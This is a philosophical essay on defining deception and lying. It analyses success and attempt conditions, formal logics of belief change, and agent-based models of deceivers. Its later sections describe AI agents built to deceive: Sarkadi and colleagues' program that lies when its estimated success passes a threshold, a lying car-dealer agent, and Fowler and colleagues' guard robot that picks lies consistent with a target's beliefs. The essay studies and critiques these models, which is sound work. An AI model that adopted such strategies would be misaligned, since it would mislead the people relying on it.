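The traditional definition also seems to require a new belief. Chisholm and Feehan recognise four effects that a deceiver can have. The target may acquire a false belief, keep one, lose a true belief, or fail to acquire a true one. They call the first two positive deception and the last two negative deception. The deceiver can either cause each effect (commission) or allow it (omission), which makes eight forms of deception.

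All four effects can occur in the sale. *b* may start with no opinion and come to believe the lie. *b* may also already think that the machine is sound and be about to call a mechanic when *a*'s assurance makes the call seem unnecessary. Chisholm and Feehan's test for the second case is that *b* would have lost or given up the belief "but for the act" of the deceiver. The Stanford entry adds a weaker version, which requires only that *b* would have been more likely to lose it. On either version, if nothing threatened the belief, *a* did not sustain it.

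The negative forms are less familiar. *b* may have heard that the machine is defective and, after talking to *a*, no longer know whether it is. Or *a* may remove a failed inspection report from the file before *b* opens it. For omission, suppose that *b*'s friend, who knows nothing about machines, tells *b* that this one is in good shape, and *a* hears this but doesn't correct him. The entry's own examples are a reader who believes a news story that you know to be false and a child who believes in Santa Claus.

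In *The Many Faces of Deception*, Sakama and Caminada (2010) translate the eight forms into logic. They use E when *a* brings about a change and F ("let it be the case") when *a* allows something to stay as it was. Heidenreich gives the formulas as follows, where C_ab φ means "*a* communicates φ to *b*".

| Effect on *b* | *a* says φ | *a* does not say ¬φ |
|---|---|---|
| *b* acquires the belief that φ | (B_a ¬φ ∧ C_ab φ) → E_a B_b φ | (B_a ¬φ ∧ ¬C_ab ¬φ) → E_a B_b φ |
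| *b* keeps the belief that φ | (B_a ¬φ ∧ C_ab φ) → F_a B_b φ | (B_a ¬φ ∧ ¬C_ab ¬φ) → F_a B_b φ |
| *b* loses the belief that ¬φ | (B_a ¬φ ∧ C_ab φ) → E_a ¬B_b ¬φ | (B_a ¬φ ∧ ¬C_ab ¬φ) → E_a ¬B_b ¬φ |
| *b* remains without the belief that ¬φ | (B_a ¬φ ∧ C_ab φ) → F_a ¬B_b ¬φ | (B_a ¬φ ∧ ¬C_ab ¬φ) → F_a ¬B_b ¬φ |

These formulas can't be right as definitions if the arrow is the ordinary "if … then", which is true whenever its "if" part is false. A seller who says nothing would satisfy every formula in the column headed "*a* says φ". A seller who tells *b* about the defect would satisfy all eight, because that seller says ¬φ and does not say φ. So would any seller who believes the machine is sound.

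Sakama and Caminada almost certainly meant something stronger than the ordinary arrow. Their abstract describes deception as a form of reasoning about causation that is "inherently nonmonotonic", meaning that further information can overturn a conclusion. For example, *a*'s lie might convince *b*, but not if a friend also warned *b*. The ordinary arrow can't represent this, because if p → q is true, then (p ∧ r) → q is true for any r.

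The connective ⇒, which Sakama and colleagues later used for deception by lying, would at least rule out the trivial cases. Because p ⇒ q implies that p and q are both true, a silent seller would not count as deceiving by speaking, and an honest seller would not count as deceiving at all.

The two columns overlap even with ⇒ in place of →. In Sakama and colleagues' logic, what an agent communicates must be consistent, so anyone who says φ does not also say ¬φ. A liar therefore meets the "if" part in both columns, and *b* may believe φ both because *a* said so and because *a* didn't mention the defect. The formulas also don't require φ to be false, so they cover mistaken deceivers. Heidenreich notes that each formula has a version with the intention I_a B_b φ and a version without it, which leaves room for unintentional deception.

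### Is keeping someone ignorant deception?

The negative forms are easier to satisfy. If *b*'s beliefs are consistent, B_b φ implies ¬B_b ¬φ, because a buyer who thinks the machine is sound doesn't also think it is defective. The converse fails for an undecided buyer, who believes neither. Suppose *b* arrives believing that the machine is defective, hears *a*'s lie and leaves undecided. *a* has failed if deception requires a false belief, but has succeeded according to Chisholm and Feehan, because *b* has lost a true belief.

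Mahon objects that making someone ignorant is not deceiving them. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Estonia is ignorant, while someone who thinks it is Riga is mistaken, and he holds that only the second person is deceived. In the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, a company erases its clients' memories of past relationships. Mahon says that this makes the clients ignorant but doesn't deceive them. Chisholm and Feehan admit that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth "deception".

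Fehige and Wessels (2019), in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, side with Chisholm and Feehan. They call it uncontroversial that a deceiver affects what the target believes, and their list of possible effects includes a true belief that weakens, vanishes or fails to arise. Mahon objects that these three effects are not enough for deception, though it may be uncontroversial that deception requires some effect.

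Their own argument also gives a reason to keep the two cases apart. They think causing a false belief is often wrong in itself, because most people want, for its own sake, not to have false beliefs. They add that someone with a false belief about a question also lacks a true one. The buyer who thinks the machine is sound and the buyer who has no idea whether it is both lack a true belief, but only the first has a false belief that she would rather not have.

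Concealment often produces a false belief about something else. If *a* removes the failed inspection report, *b* may have no opinion about the machine but will probably believe that the file is complete. If so, *a* has deceived *b* about the file, even by Mahon's standard. The dispute is about cases in which no such belief arises, as when *a* distracts a forgetful buyer until the buyer no longer remembers the defect. The dispute affects how we would check whether an attempt succeeded. If we ask *b* whether the machine is sound and *b* says "I don't know", *a* may have succeeded according to Chisholm and Feehan but not according to Mahon.

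Counting omissions as deception widens the definition further. Chisholm and Feehan allow deception to be unintentional, so their account seems to cover a passer-by who knows about the defect, hears *b* praising the machine and walks on without thinking about it. The passer-by has allowed *b* to keep a false belief. Requiring an intention would exclude the passer-by but not *a*, who says nothing in the hope that *b* will buy.

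### How the belief came about

When *b* ignores *a* and believes a friend, *a* has not deceived *b*. Requiring a causal link between *a*'s act and *b*'s belief excludes that case, but not every causal link is enough. In one of the entry's examples, Andrew makes Ben believe that there are vampires in England by operating on Ben's brain or drugging him. Andrew has intentionally caused a false belief, but Mahon and others deny that he has deceived Ben, because Ben's belief does not rest on evidence that Andrew provided. Cohen (2017) also argues in *Manipulation and Deception* that manipulation can cause false beliefs without being deceptive.

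On Mahon's strict version of the evidence condition, Andrew deceives Ben if he writes a book that claims to prove there are vampires in England and the book convinces Ben, but not if he only gets Ben to read such a book by someone else. This seems too narrow for the sale, because a seller who hands over another person's glowing report, knowing that it is wrong, has surely deceived a buyer who relies on it. The condition works better if it also covers evidence that the deceiver shows to the target.

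The evidence condition and the "but for" test can give different results. Suppose that *a* lies to *b* that a machine is fine. *b* distrusts this assurance and decides to ring a mechanic, but dials a wrong number. The joker who answers says that the machine is fine, and *b* believes him, so *a* gets the intended result by a fluke. *b* would not have made the call but for *a*'s lie, so the lie is among the causes of the false belief. However, *b* did not rely on anything *a* said, and it would be strange to say that *a* had deceived *b*.

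Now suppose *a* and the friend both tell *b* that the machine is sound, and *b* would have believed either one alone. Without *a*'s lie, *b* would still have believed φ, so *a* fails the "but for" test. But *b* did rely partly on *a*'s word, which satisfies the evidence condition. Here too the evidence condition gives the more natural answer, at least if *b* formed the belief from both statements at once. If *b* had made up her mind before *a* lied, the lie may have added nothing.

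### The speaker who expects distrust

Suppose that *b* thinks *a* is a crook and believes the opposite of whatever *a* says about machines. Out of kindness, *a* wants *b* to know that the machine is defective. An honest warning would convince *b* that the machine is sound, so *a* says that it is sound, and *b* concludes that it is defective. *a* has made the same statement as the ordinary liar and also disbelieves it, but *b* now has the true belief that *a* wanted *b* to have.

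The Stanford entry calls cases like this "altruistic lies". They are not lies on the traditional definition, because the speaker does not intend the listener to believe the statement. LIE_ab(φ) is false here for the same reason. *a* has not deceived *b* about the machine either.

But *a* may still have deceived *b* about *a*'s own mind. What *b* gets wrong depends on why *b* distrusts *a*. If *b* thinks *a* is dishonest, *b* rightly infers that *a* believes the machine is defective, but wrongly thinks that *a* wants to hide this. In symbols, B_b I_a B_b φ is true and I_a B_b φ is false. If *b* instead thinks *a* is sincere but always wrong about machines, *b* wrongly believes that *a* thinks the machine is sound (B_b B_a φ).

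In both versions, *a*'s plan works only if *b* has the false belief about *a*, so *a* can hardly dismiss that belief as an accident. Here *a* tells *b* the truth about the machine by deceiving *b* about *a*. The deception may well be harmless or even kind, but none of these definitions requires harm.

An untrue statement can also leave the listener with no false belief. In one of the entry's examples, a servant tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home". If both understand this as a polite way of saying that the visit is inconvenient, the visitor has no false belief about Madam or the servant's intentions.

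A double bluff, the reverse of the distrusted warning, uses a true statement to produce a false belief. The entry illustrates it with a joke about two travellers on a train from Moscow. Pavel says that he is going to Pinsk, which is true. Trofim calls him a liar for saying Pinsk to make Trofim think he is going to Minsk, when he really is going to Pinsk. If that was Pavel's plan, it failed. It would have succeeded if Trofim had simply disbelieved him and concluded that he was going to Minsk.

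### What makes a failure an attempt?

An attempt to deceive requires an aim, whether or not we build intention into H. When *a* convinces *b* by accident, *b* still ends up with a false belief, but when *a* fails to convince *b*, *b*'s beliefs may not change at all. Whether *a* attempted to deceive *b* then has to depend on *a*. If *a* repaints the machine green because *a* likes green, and *b* ignores the paint, *a* has not tried to deceive anyone.

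Aiming to convince *b* is not enough either. A seller who believes the machine is sound but can't persuade a suspicious buyer has failed at honest persuasion. H_a B_b φ is true of both this seller and the liar, but only the liar meets the disbelief condition, B_a ¬φ. The condition can be weakened to ¬B_a φ to cover someone like Michael, who has no idea about the bridge. If the machine is defective, the honest seller wants *b* to believe something false but is still not trying to give *b* a false belief.

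Whether an attempt counts as attempted deception also depends on the intended method. If using a drug to make *b* believe φ is not deception, then trying to do so is not attempted deception, even though it is an attempt to cause a false belief. *a* must be trying to convince *b* with evidence, even if the evidence is hopelessly bad.

A harder question is whether *a* must think the attempt can work. Carson describes two cynical negotiators who routinely misstate their limits. Each knows that the other does this and that the other knows the same about him. When one says "That is the highest I can go", he doesn't expect the other to believe him. The Stanford entry cites the view, held by Don Fallis among others, that you cannot "intend to do something that you do not expect to succeed at". If this is right, the negotiator does not intend to deceive.

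But an attempt to deceive doesn't require expecting success. Suppose that *a* phones a hundred people and tells each one that the machine is sound, hoping that one will believe it. *a* doesn't expect any particular call to work, but each call is clearly an attempt. Meggle's definition of successful deception has a similar problem, because it requires *a* to believe that if *a* communicates the evidence, *b* will believe φ. If one of the hundred people believes the lie, the definition doesn't count this as successful deception, because *a* didn't believe that call would work.

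A more plausible condition requires only that *a* not rule out success. We can write this as ¬B_a ¬B_b φ, where B_b φ means that *b* believes φ after hearing *a*. The cold caller meets this condition. The negotiator doesn't if he is certain that the other will not believe him. Nor does a seller who reads out a sales script knowing that the buyer has read the mechanic's report.

This can still seem too lenient to liars with a bad reputation. Carson complains that on Chisholm and Feehan's definition of lying, a notoriously dishonest person can't lie to people he knows distrust him. That result is easier to accept for attempted deception. Distrust usually leaves some chance of success, and if the speaker is sure there is none, it is hard to see how he could be trying to deceive his listeners about φ. He might still be trying to make them believe he is sincere.

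### Intention and success

The table classifies cases by *a*'s aim and the effect on *b*. We assume that the machine is defective and leave out the negative forms.

| | *b* believes φ because of *a* | *b* does not believe φ because of *a* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* aimed to give *b* a false belief | Intentional deception: *b* believes *a*'s lie | Failed attempt: *b* is an expert and sees the defect |
| *a* had no such aim | Unintended deception: *b* takes *a*'s fresh paint as a sign of good condition | No deception: *b* ignores the paint |

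Attempted deception covers the whole top row. Intentional deception covers only the left-hand cell of that row, because it requires *b* to have the false belief. The two are easy to confuse because both involve an aim, and because "attempted" often implies failure in everyday English, as in "attempted murder".

The same act can belong in different cells for different propositions or people. The kind seller with a bad reputation doesn't try to deceive *b* about the machine but does deceive *b* about the seller's aims. A seller whose lie fails to convince *b* may still deceive an eavesdropper by accident.

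Philosophers disagree about whether the bottom left-hand cell counts as deception, because they disagree about whether deception must be intentional. Some, including Chisholm and Feehan, Jonathan Adler and Bernard Gert, allow unintended deception. Others, including Leonard Linsky, Annette Barnes, Carson and Jennifer Saul, don't, but they can still describe such cases as misleading, since they use "mislead" for causing a false belief with or without the intention. Heidenreich includes intention among his criteria because most of the authors he consulted do, but a majority among philosophers is weak support when the dispute is partly about how to use a word.

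Biology offers a better reason to allow deception without intention. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, point out that the traditional analysis excludes much of the deception found among animals. Fireflies and butterflies have evolved to mislead predators or prey, but they aren't sophisticated enough to intend that another animal have a false belief. Several researchers call this "functional deception".

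These animals would also belong in the bottom left-hand cell if their targets can have beliefs, but they differ from the seller with the green paint. The paint misled *b* by coincidence, while the firefly has its signal because such signals misled other animals in the past. The reason for counting fireflies as deceivers therefore doesn't apply to every accident, and someone could accept functional deception and still say that the seller merely misled *b*.

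### Is deception an attempt that succeeds?

If deception must be intentional, it is roughly attempted deception that succeeds. Chisholm and Feehan can't accept this definition, since they recognise unintended deception, which involves no attempt. Success also requires more than *b*'s believing φ, because the belief must be false and *a* must have caused it. The mistaken deceiver gets *b* to believe what *a* said, but the attempt doesn't produce a false belief about the machine. When the friend convinces *b*, *b* has the false belief that *a* was aiming at, but not because of *a*.

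Combining the two action operators and adding falsity deals with both cases:

¬φ ∧ B_a ¬φ ∧ H_a B_b φ ∧ E_a B_b φ

This means that the machine is defective, *a* believes that it is, *a* tries to make *b* believe otherwise, and *a* causes *b* to believe otherwise. But *a* might try to cause the belief in one way and actually cause it in another. Suppose that *a* tells *b* that the machine is sound, and *b* doesn't believe it. *b* then notices the fresh green paint, which *a* applied last week only because *a* liked the colour, and concludes that someone has looked after the machine and that it is sound. Every part of the formula is true, although the attempt failed and *b* got the false belief from something *a* did without trying to deceive anyone.

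For deception by lying, the formula ¬φ ∧ (LIE_ab(φ) ⇒ B_b φ) avoids this problem, provided that the worlds we select to evaluate ⇒ include one where *a* tells the same lie about a machine that still has its old, peeling paint.

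## What decides whether the target believes the deceiver?

The formula LIE_ab(φ) ⇒ B_b φ means that *b* believes φ as a consequence of *a*'s lie, but it doesn't explain why the lie worked on *b*. If two buyers hear the same claim from a seller and only one believes it, they may have believed different things beforehand, or they may treat other people's claims differently. Dynamic epistemic logic can represent some of these differences. It treats a message as an operation that turns one model of the agents' beliefs into another, so we can work out what *b* will believe after the message from what *b* believed before it.

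### A lie as an operation on beliefs

In the two-world model of the sale, the machine is sound in w₁ and defective in w₂, the actual world. *b* is undecided, so *b*'s arrows from each world lead to both. *a* then says that the machine is sound.

The simplest operation deletes every arrow of *b*'s that leads to a world where φ is false. Of *b*'s two arrows from w₂, only the one to w₁ remains, so *b* now falsely believes φ. *a*'s arrows don't change. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011; a version was later published as *Dynamics of Lying*) requires exactly this of a successful lie: B_a ¬φ is true before and after the lie, and B_b φ is true after it.

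*On the Logic of Lying* gets the same result by modeling the lie itself. The model has two events. In one, *a* lies, which can happen only in a world where *a* believes φ is false. In the other, *a* truthfully announces φ, which can happen only in a world where φ is true. Agent *a* knows which event is taking place, but when *a* lies, *b* thinks it is the truthful announcement.

To find out what everyone believes afterwards, we pair each world with each event that can happen in it. This leaves two pairs, w₂ with the lie and w₁ with the truthful announcement. *b* has an arrow from one pair to another only if *b* had an arrow from the first pair's world to the second's and takes the first pair's event to be the second's. From the actual pair, w₂ with the lie, *b*'s only arrow therefore leads to w₁ with the truthful announcement, so *b* believes that the machine is sound and that *a* was honest.

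We need both events. If we modelled the lie only as a truthful announcement of φ, the announcement couldn't happen in w₂, and the new model would have no actual world.

So far *b* has dropped the worlds where φ is false. When the model includes the speaker as well as the listener, van Ditmarsch has the listener keep the worlds where the speaker *believes* φ. With two worlds this makes no difference, because *a* is right in both. But suppose *b* also considers w₃ possible, where the machine is defective but *a* believes it works. After *a*'s statement *b* keeps w₁ and w₃, and so believes that *a* is sincere but still doesn't know whether the machine works. *a*'s lie gives *b* a false belief about the machine only if *b* thinks *a* is in a position to know. *On the Logic of Lying* points out that courts similarly assume an alibi witness knows where the accused was, even if nobody can check.

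### When *b* already believes the opposite

Suppose instead that *b* is already convinced that the machine is defective, so all of *b*'s arrows lead to w₂. If we model the lie by deleting the arrows to worlds where φ is false, *b* has none left. An agent believes whatever is true in every world it considers possible, so *b* now believes everything, including both φ and ¬φ. This violates KD45, which requires consistent beliefs.

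A true statement can cause the same problem. *On the Logic of Lying* gives the case of an agent who falsely believes something and then hears that it is false. If *b* has believed the lie and a mechanic reports the defect the next day, deleting arrows leaves *b* believing everything rather than correcting the mistake. An operation that only deletes arrows can therefore model how people are deceived, but not how they later learn the truth.

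Van Ditmarsch compares three kinds of listener, who differ in what they do with a claim that conflicts with their beliefs.

| Listener | *b* was undecided | *b* believed ¬φ |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything, even at the price of inconsistency | *b* believes φ | *b* believes both φ and ¬φ |
| Accepts only what is consistent with existing beliefs | *b* believes φ | *b* still believes ¬φ |
| Accepts everything and revises existing beliefs to fit | *b* believes φ | *b* gives up ¬φ and believes φ |

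The middle column is the same in every row, so we can't tell from an undecided buyer's reaction which kind of listener the buyer is. We would have to see what happens when *a* contradicts something the buyer already believes.

Van Ditmarsch illustrates extreme credulity with the film *The Invention of Lying*, set in a world where nobody has lied before. Mark has $300 in his account and tells the bank clerk he has $800. She can see $300 on her screen, concludes that the account data must be wrong, and hands him $800. The clerk seems to me to match the third listener in the table, since she gives up her belief that the screen is right and accepts what Mark says. Mark's friends in the café are closer to the first listener. When he tells them he has only one arm, they commiserate, even though he is gesturing with both.

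The second listener, whom van Ditmarsch calls sceptical, can still be affected by the lie. *Editors’ Review and Introduction* (van Ditmarsch, Hendriks and Verbrugge, 2020) describes Alice and Carol, who both know that Bob is not a spy, though neither knows that the other knows. Alice tells Carol that Bob is a spy. Carol still believes that he isn't, but she now thinks Alice believes he is. In the sale, Carol corresponds to the buyer who considers both w₂ and w₃ possible and then keeps only w₃.

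If *b* is sure that *a* has inspected the machine, *b* also rules out w₃ and can't explain *a*'s statement as an honest mistake. *b* then has to decide what *a* is trying to do.

### Ranking the possibilities

Arrows alone don't let the third listener revise a belief. An arrow either leads to a world or doesn't, so once *b* has excluded w₁, *b* can't return to it. Plausibility models, which Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets have used to study lying, instead rank worlds from more to less plausible, and *b* believes whatever is true in the most plausible ones. If *b* thinks the machine is defective, w₂ ranks above w₁, but w₁ remains in the model. When *b* accepts *a*'s claim, w₁ moves above w₂. The mechanic's report can later reverse the order.

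For Baltag and Smets, how *b* changes the ranking depends on how much *b* trusts the source. If *b* regards the source as infallible, *b* deletes every world that conflicts with the claim. If *b* trusts it strongly but not absolutely, *b* moves all the worlds that fit the claim above all those that don't. If *b* barely trusts it, *b* moves only the most plausible of the worlds that fit the claim to the top and leaves the rest in their old order.

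With only two worlds, the last two have the same effect, so we need a third world to tell them apart. Suppose *b* thinks it most plausible that the machine is defective and has its original motor. A sound machine with a new motor is the next most plausible, and a sound machine with its original motor is the least. *a* says that the machine is sound. If *b* trusts *a* strongly, both sound worlds become more plausible than the defective one, but if *b* barely trusts *a*, only the sound world with the new motor does. Either way, *b* now believes that the machine is sound.

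Then *b* opens the housing and finds the original motor. The strongly trusting buyer still believes that the machine is sound, because a sound machine with the original motor comes next in the ranking. The barely trusting buyer goes back to thinking it is defective. Both buyers were deceived straight after the conversation, but a single observation was enough to correct one of them. So a success condition has to specify a time. I don't think there is one right time, but for the seller the relevant one is presumably when *b* pays.

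### What modelling the successful lie leaves out

This work concentrates on lies that the listener believes. In van Ditmarsch's models, messages arrive instantly and are never lost, and *b* accepts a claim unless *b* already believes the opposite. He starts with this case because, according to psychology, people usually believe what others tell them, and checking takes effort. *On the Logic of Lying* explicitly models only what *b* does with information "after the decision to accept that information". In its treatment of the game Liar's Dice, by contrast, players never believe each other's claims.

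The speaker's intention is also missing, although both papers include it when they define lying in words. Van Ditmarsch requires only that the speaker believes the claim is false. He considers stronger conditions, such as that the listener doesn't already believe the opposite, or that the speaker thinks the listener doesn't, but rejects them because a liar may not know whether they are met.

In return, we can calculate the effect precisely: what *b* believes about the machine, what *b* believes about *a*, and what an eavesdropper believes about both. None of this depends on *a*'s motives. Similarly, the theory of belief revision covers how to fit new information into a set of beliefs, but not why anyone accepted it.

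But the logic can't distinguish trying to deceive from not trying. Someone who sarcastically says "Everybody is going to be rich" believes it is false and expects nobody to believe it, yet satisfies van Ditmarsch's precondition for a lie. More importantly for the sale, the table above leaves out a buyer who was undecided and doesn't trust *a*, because all three listeners accept any claim that doesn't conflict with their beliefs. *b*'s distrust, the most ordinary reason for a lie to fail, would have to be modelled separately.

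### Lies that become true

Treating a lie as an operation also lets us ask whether the statement is false before the lie or after it. Suppose *a* tells the undecided *b*, "Either this machine is sound, or you think it is." The statement is false when *a* says it, because the machine is defective and *b* has no opinion. It is true in w₁, where the machine is sound, so if *b* accepts it, *b* keeps only w₁ and comes to believe that the machine is sound. That belief makes the second half of the statement true, so the whole statement is now true, even though the machine is still defective.

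Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang call these "true lies", according to van Ditmarsch, Hendriks and Verbrugge, who take the general form of the example ("p or you believe that p") from them. *b* has still been deceived about the machine, even though the sentence *a* uttered is true by the end of the conversation.

Believing a statement can also make it false. If *a* says "The machine is sound and you don't believe it", a trusting *b* comes to believe the first half, which makes the second half false. *b* can't consistently believe the whole sentence afterwards. Van Ditmarsch therefore counts such a lie as successful if *b* ends up believing that the machine is sound, regardless of what *b* believes about the rest. For statements about beliefs, we have to define success by which proposition *a* wanted *b* to believe, not by whether *b* believes what *a* said.

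A lie can also become true because of how its victim responds. In a puzzle that van Ditmarsch discusses, Anne and Bill each hear a natural number in private, and both know that the two numbers are one apart. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne first says, truthfully, that she doesn't know Bill's number. This rules out her having 0, because she would then have known that Bill had 1. Bill then lies that he knows Anne's number.

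Anne believes him. She knows he has 1 or 3. If he had 3, he couldn't tell whether she had 2 or 4. If he had 1, he would be choosing between 0 and 2, and her own remark has just ruled out 0. So she wrongly concludes that he has 1, and sincerely announces that she knows his number.

Bill infers from her announcement that she has 2. If she had 4, she would have expected him to have 3 or 5. He could not have known her number with either, so she would have had no reason to believe him or to claim that she knew his. His statement that he knew her number was a lie when he made it, but it is now true, and he learned the number only because the lie deceived her.

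### Showing and hiding

*a* may be able to deceive *b* without saying anything. *Beyond the Spell* (Icard and Fervari 2024) extends dynamic epistemic logic from telling to showing. Its logic has separate symbols for what an agent observes and what the agent believes, because someone lost in thought can look out at a street and form no belief about the car that passes. An action can change both. The logic also distinguishes failing to observe that a machine is cracked from observing that it is not cracked.

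Deception can involve simulation, which means showing something false, and dissimulation, which means hiding something true. The French Drop, a conjuring trick, uses both. The magician pretends to pass a coin from her left hand to her right while keeping it concealed in her left palm. The audience fails to see that the coin is still in the left hand and believes it has moved to the right.

A seller can do the same. Painting over the crack is dissimulation, and it works if *b* doesn't see the crack. Fitting a temperature gauge that always points to "normal" is simulation, and it works only if *b* looks at the gauge and believes it. Icard and Fervari count both as successful misdirection, so they agree with Chisholm and Feehan that keeping someone from a true belief is enough for deception.

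They also hold that showing someone something always produces a belief, because it draws the person's attention to it. This is true if "showing" only counts when it succeeds, but a person can pay attention to something without believing it. Another magician in the audience would watch the false pass as closely as anyone and still know where the coin was. Similarly, a buyer who has owned one of these machines may look closely at the gauge without believing its reading.

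### How a deceiver predicts what *b* will conclude

*a* has to decide what to say before any of this happens in *b*. According to *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024), a deceiver must know which actions create or reinforce false beliefs, and which avoid giving away its real intentions. It can work this out by putting itself in the other agent's place. A model of what another agent believes, wants and will infer is called a theory of mind.

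Sarkadi's *Deception* (2018) gives a simple version. The deceiver wants the target to believe q, and knows that p is false and that the target accepts p → q. So it says p, and the target infers q. In the sale, p is φ, "the machine is sound", and q can be "the machine is worth the asking price". *a* never mentions the price and needs to know only that *b* will infer q from φ.

Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, turned this into a program. They define deception as an intention to make the target believe something the deceiver thinks is false, in order to achieve a further goal. They define successful deception separately, so an attempt counts as deception even if the target isn't fooled. The deceiver does need a theory of mind. If *b* draws a false conclusion from something *a* did at random, they don't count it as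 deception, because *a* never reasoned about what *b* would infer.

Their deceiver considers its possible statements one at a time. In the sale, *a* can say that the machine is defective or that it is sound. *a* first imagines saying that it is defective. *a* supposes that *b* would believe this, but finds nothing among the beliefs it already attributes to *b* that would then lead *b* to q. *a* then imagines saying that the machine is sound (φ). *a* supposes that *b* would believe φ and already accepts φ → q, so *b* would conclude q, which is what *a* wants.

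*a* doesn't lie yet. *a* may be wrong about what *b* believes, and *b* may not trust *a*, so *a* first estimates the chance of success by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1:

estimated success = *b*'s trust in *a* × *a*'s communicative skill × *a*'s confidence in its theory of *b*'s mind

Communicative skill here means how well *a* can estimate *b*'s trust in it. *a* lies if its estimate reaches a threshold and is otherwise honest. The threshold is 0.75 for a "cautious" deceiver and 0.25 for a "reckless" one. *b* believes *a* if *b*'s actual trust reaches a threshold of its own, which is 0.75 for a "sceptical" target and 0.25 for a "credulous" one. Otherwise, *b* believes the opposite of what *a* says.

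Sarkadi and colleagues work through a case with a trust of 0.4 and a value of 0.8 for both skill and confidence. The estimate is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.26. Their deceiver is cautious, so it tells the truth. In the sale, this means *a* admits that the machine is defective. But the target is sceptical and its trust is too low, so *b* takes the admission for a lie and believes that the machine is sound. *b* then concludes that the machine is worth the price, which is the outcome *a* wanted but had stopped trying to bring about.

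The same numbers give a different result for each pairing of deceiver and target. The authors' tables cover all four.

| | Sceptical *b* | Credulous *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious *a* says the machine is defective | *b* believes it is sound and concludes q | *b* believes it is defective |
| Reckless *a* says the machine is sound | *b* believes it is defective: a failed attempt | *b* believes it is sound and concludes q |

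They also programmed the model in Jason, a language for writing agents, which labels each belief with its source. If the seller says that a car is safe, the buyer's program stores that claim with the seller as its source. Their example is a reckless car dealer who believes that a BMW is unsafe and wants a sceptical customer to buy it. Trust, skill and confidence are all 0.8, so the estimate is 0.51 and the dealer lies. The customer's trust of 0.8 is above the threshold for a sceptic, so he believes the dealer and concludes that he should buy the car. An earlier car dealer by some of the same researchers could also lie and bullshit, but it assumed complete certainty about the customer and didn't simulate the customer's reasoning.

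### Are sceptics easy to deceive?

The authors consider the case of the honest seller and the sceptical buyer their most significant result. They call it unintended deception and conclude that scepticism can be harmful. *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020) also calls the result critical and reports that strongly sceptical agents are prone to such deception.

I'm not convinced that this result tells us much about scepticism. It depends on the rule that a distrustful *b* believes the opposite of what *a* says. A buyer who doesn't trust a seller would usually disregard what the seller says and stay undecided. If *b* did that, the honest seller would leave *b* undecided, and there would be no unintended deception. The model's credulous targets also reverse what they hear when their trust is below 0.25, so the reversal causes the unintended deception, and sceptics only differ in doing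 it over a wider range of trust. The buyer who met the kind seller with a bad reputation did reverse everything, but on a rather definite assumption about that seller, and "sceptical" seems the wrong word for that.

The case is also a problem for the paper's definition of successful deception, which is that the target's final conclusion is one the deceiver wants it to reach and believes to be false. The honest seller and the sceptical buyer meet this definition because, like O'Neill's, it leaves out what *a* did. The paper's definition of deception, which requires an intention, therefore has to exclude the case.

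In the model, a lie can fail only when a reckless seller meets a sceptical buyer. The seller's estimate is *b*'s trust multiplied by two numbers that are at most 1, so it can never be higher than *b*'s trust. A cautious seller lies only if the estimate is at least 0.75, which means *b*'s trust is also at least 0.75, enough for even a sceptic to believe the lie. For the same reason, a reckless seller's lie to a credulous buyer always works. Because *b* always believes the lie when *b*'s trust reaches the threshold and never does otherwise, the estimate isn't really the chance that *b* will believe it. In the car sale, the dealer puts his chances at about half, although the customer is certain to believe him.

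Sarkadi and colleagues deliberately leave out one difficulty. Their deceiver's target has no view yet about the conclusion the deceiver has in mind, because a target who already believed the opposite would need some way of choosing between the two beliefs. Van Ditmarsch's three listeners each make that choice in a different way. His models can handle a *b* who already believes ¬φ but not an undecided *b* who distrusts *a*, while Sarkadi and colleagues can handle the second case but not the first.

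### Choosing a lie that fits

In *Robotic Misdirection, For Good Causes* (2017), Fowler, Thieme and Licato take the target's earlier beliefs into account. Their example is a robot that guards a laboratory and has orders to avoid conflict. When a would-be thief asks to be let in, the robot lies that it no longer has the key. To choose a lie, it discards any false statement that contradicts what the target already believes, and any that wouldn't lead the target to act as the robot wants. It can add supporting statements to make the lie fit.

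Suppose *b* knows the machine broke down in April. "It has never given any trouble" would fail the first test because it contradicts what *b* knows. "We replaced the motor in May" is consistent with what *b* believes, and makes it easier for *b* to accept that the machine is in good condition now.

Fowler and colleagues list three ways the strategy can fail. The lie may turn out to conflict with what the target believes, and the target then stops trusting the speaker. The target may reject a claim it could have accepted without contradiction. Or the target may believe the lie and still not do what the deceiver wanted. Fowler and colleagues call the second case irrational and don't count it against the deceiver's strategy.

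Calling the second target irrational seems unfair to buyers. *a*'s claim that the motor is new may be consistent with everything *b* believes, but so is the possibility that *a* is making it up, so *b* needs a reason other than consistency to believe *a*. An agent that expects *b* to accept whatever *b* can't refute has a poor theory of *b*'s mind.

The third failure assumes that deception succeeds only if the target acts on the false belief. If *b* believes that the machine is sound and worth the price but has no money, *a* has deceived *b* by most of the definitions so far, and by the definition of success in Sarkadi and colleagues' 2019 paper. For Fowler and colleagues, *a*'s strategic deception has failed. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* also requires the deceiver to achieve its further goal, although it summarises the same line of work as the 2019 paper. An advantage of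 this standard is that a purchase is easier to observe than a belief. But a purchase is weaker evidence of deception, because *b* might knowingly buy a defective machine for parts.

### When the prediction is wrong

A deceiver that plans in this way predicts how *b*'s beliefs will change, and the attempt often fails because they change differently. For example, suppose Anne opens the conversation by falsely telling Bill that she knows his number. Bill has 3, so he knows that she has 2 or 4 and couldn't know his number with either. He doesn't believe her. Anne couldn't have foreseen this, because as far as she knew, Bill might have had 1. He would then have believed her and wrongly concluded that she had 0.

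An attempt to deceive can fail even when the deceiver's prediction was right. The seller who phones a hundred people, for example, correctly expects most of the calls to fail. A prediction can also be wrong when no one is trying to deceive, as when the cautious seller admits the defect and the buyer concludes that the machine is fine.

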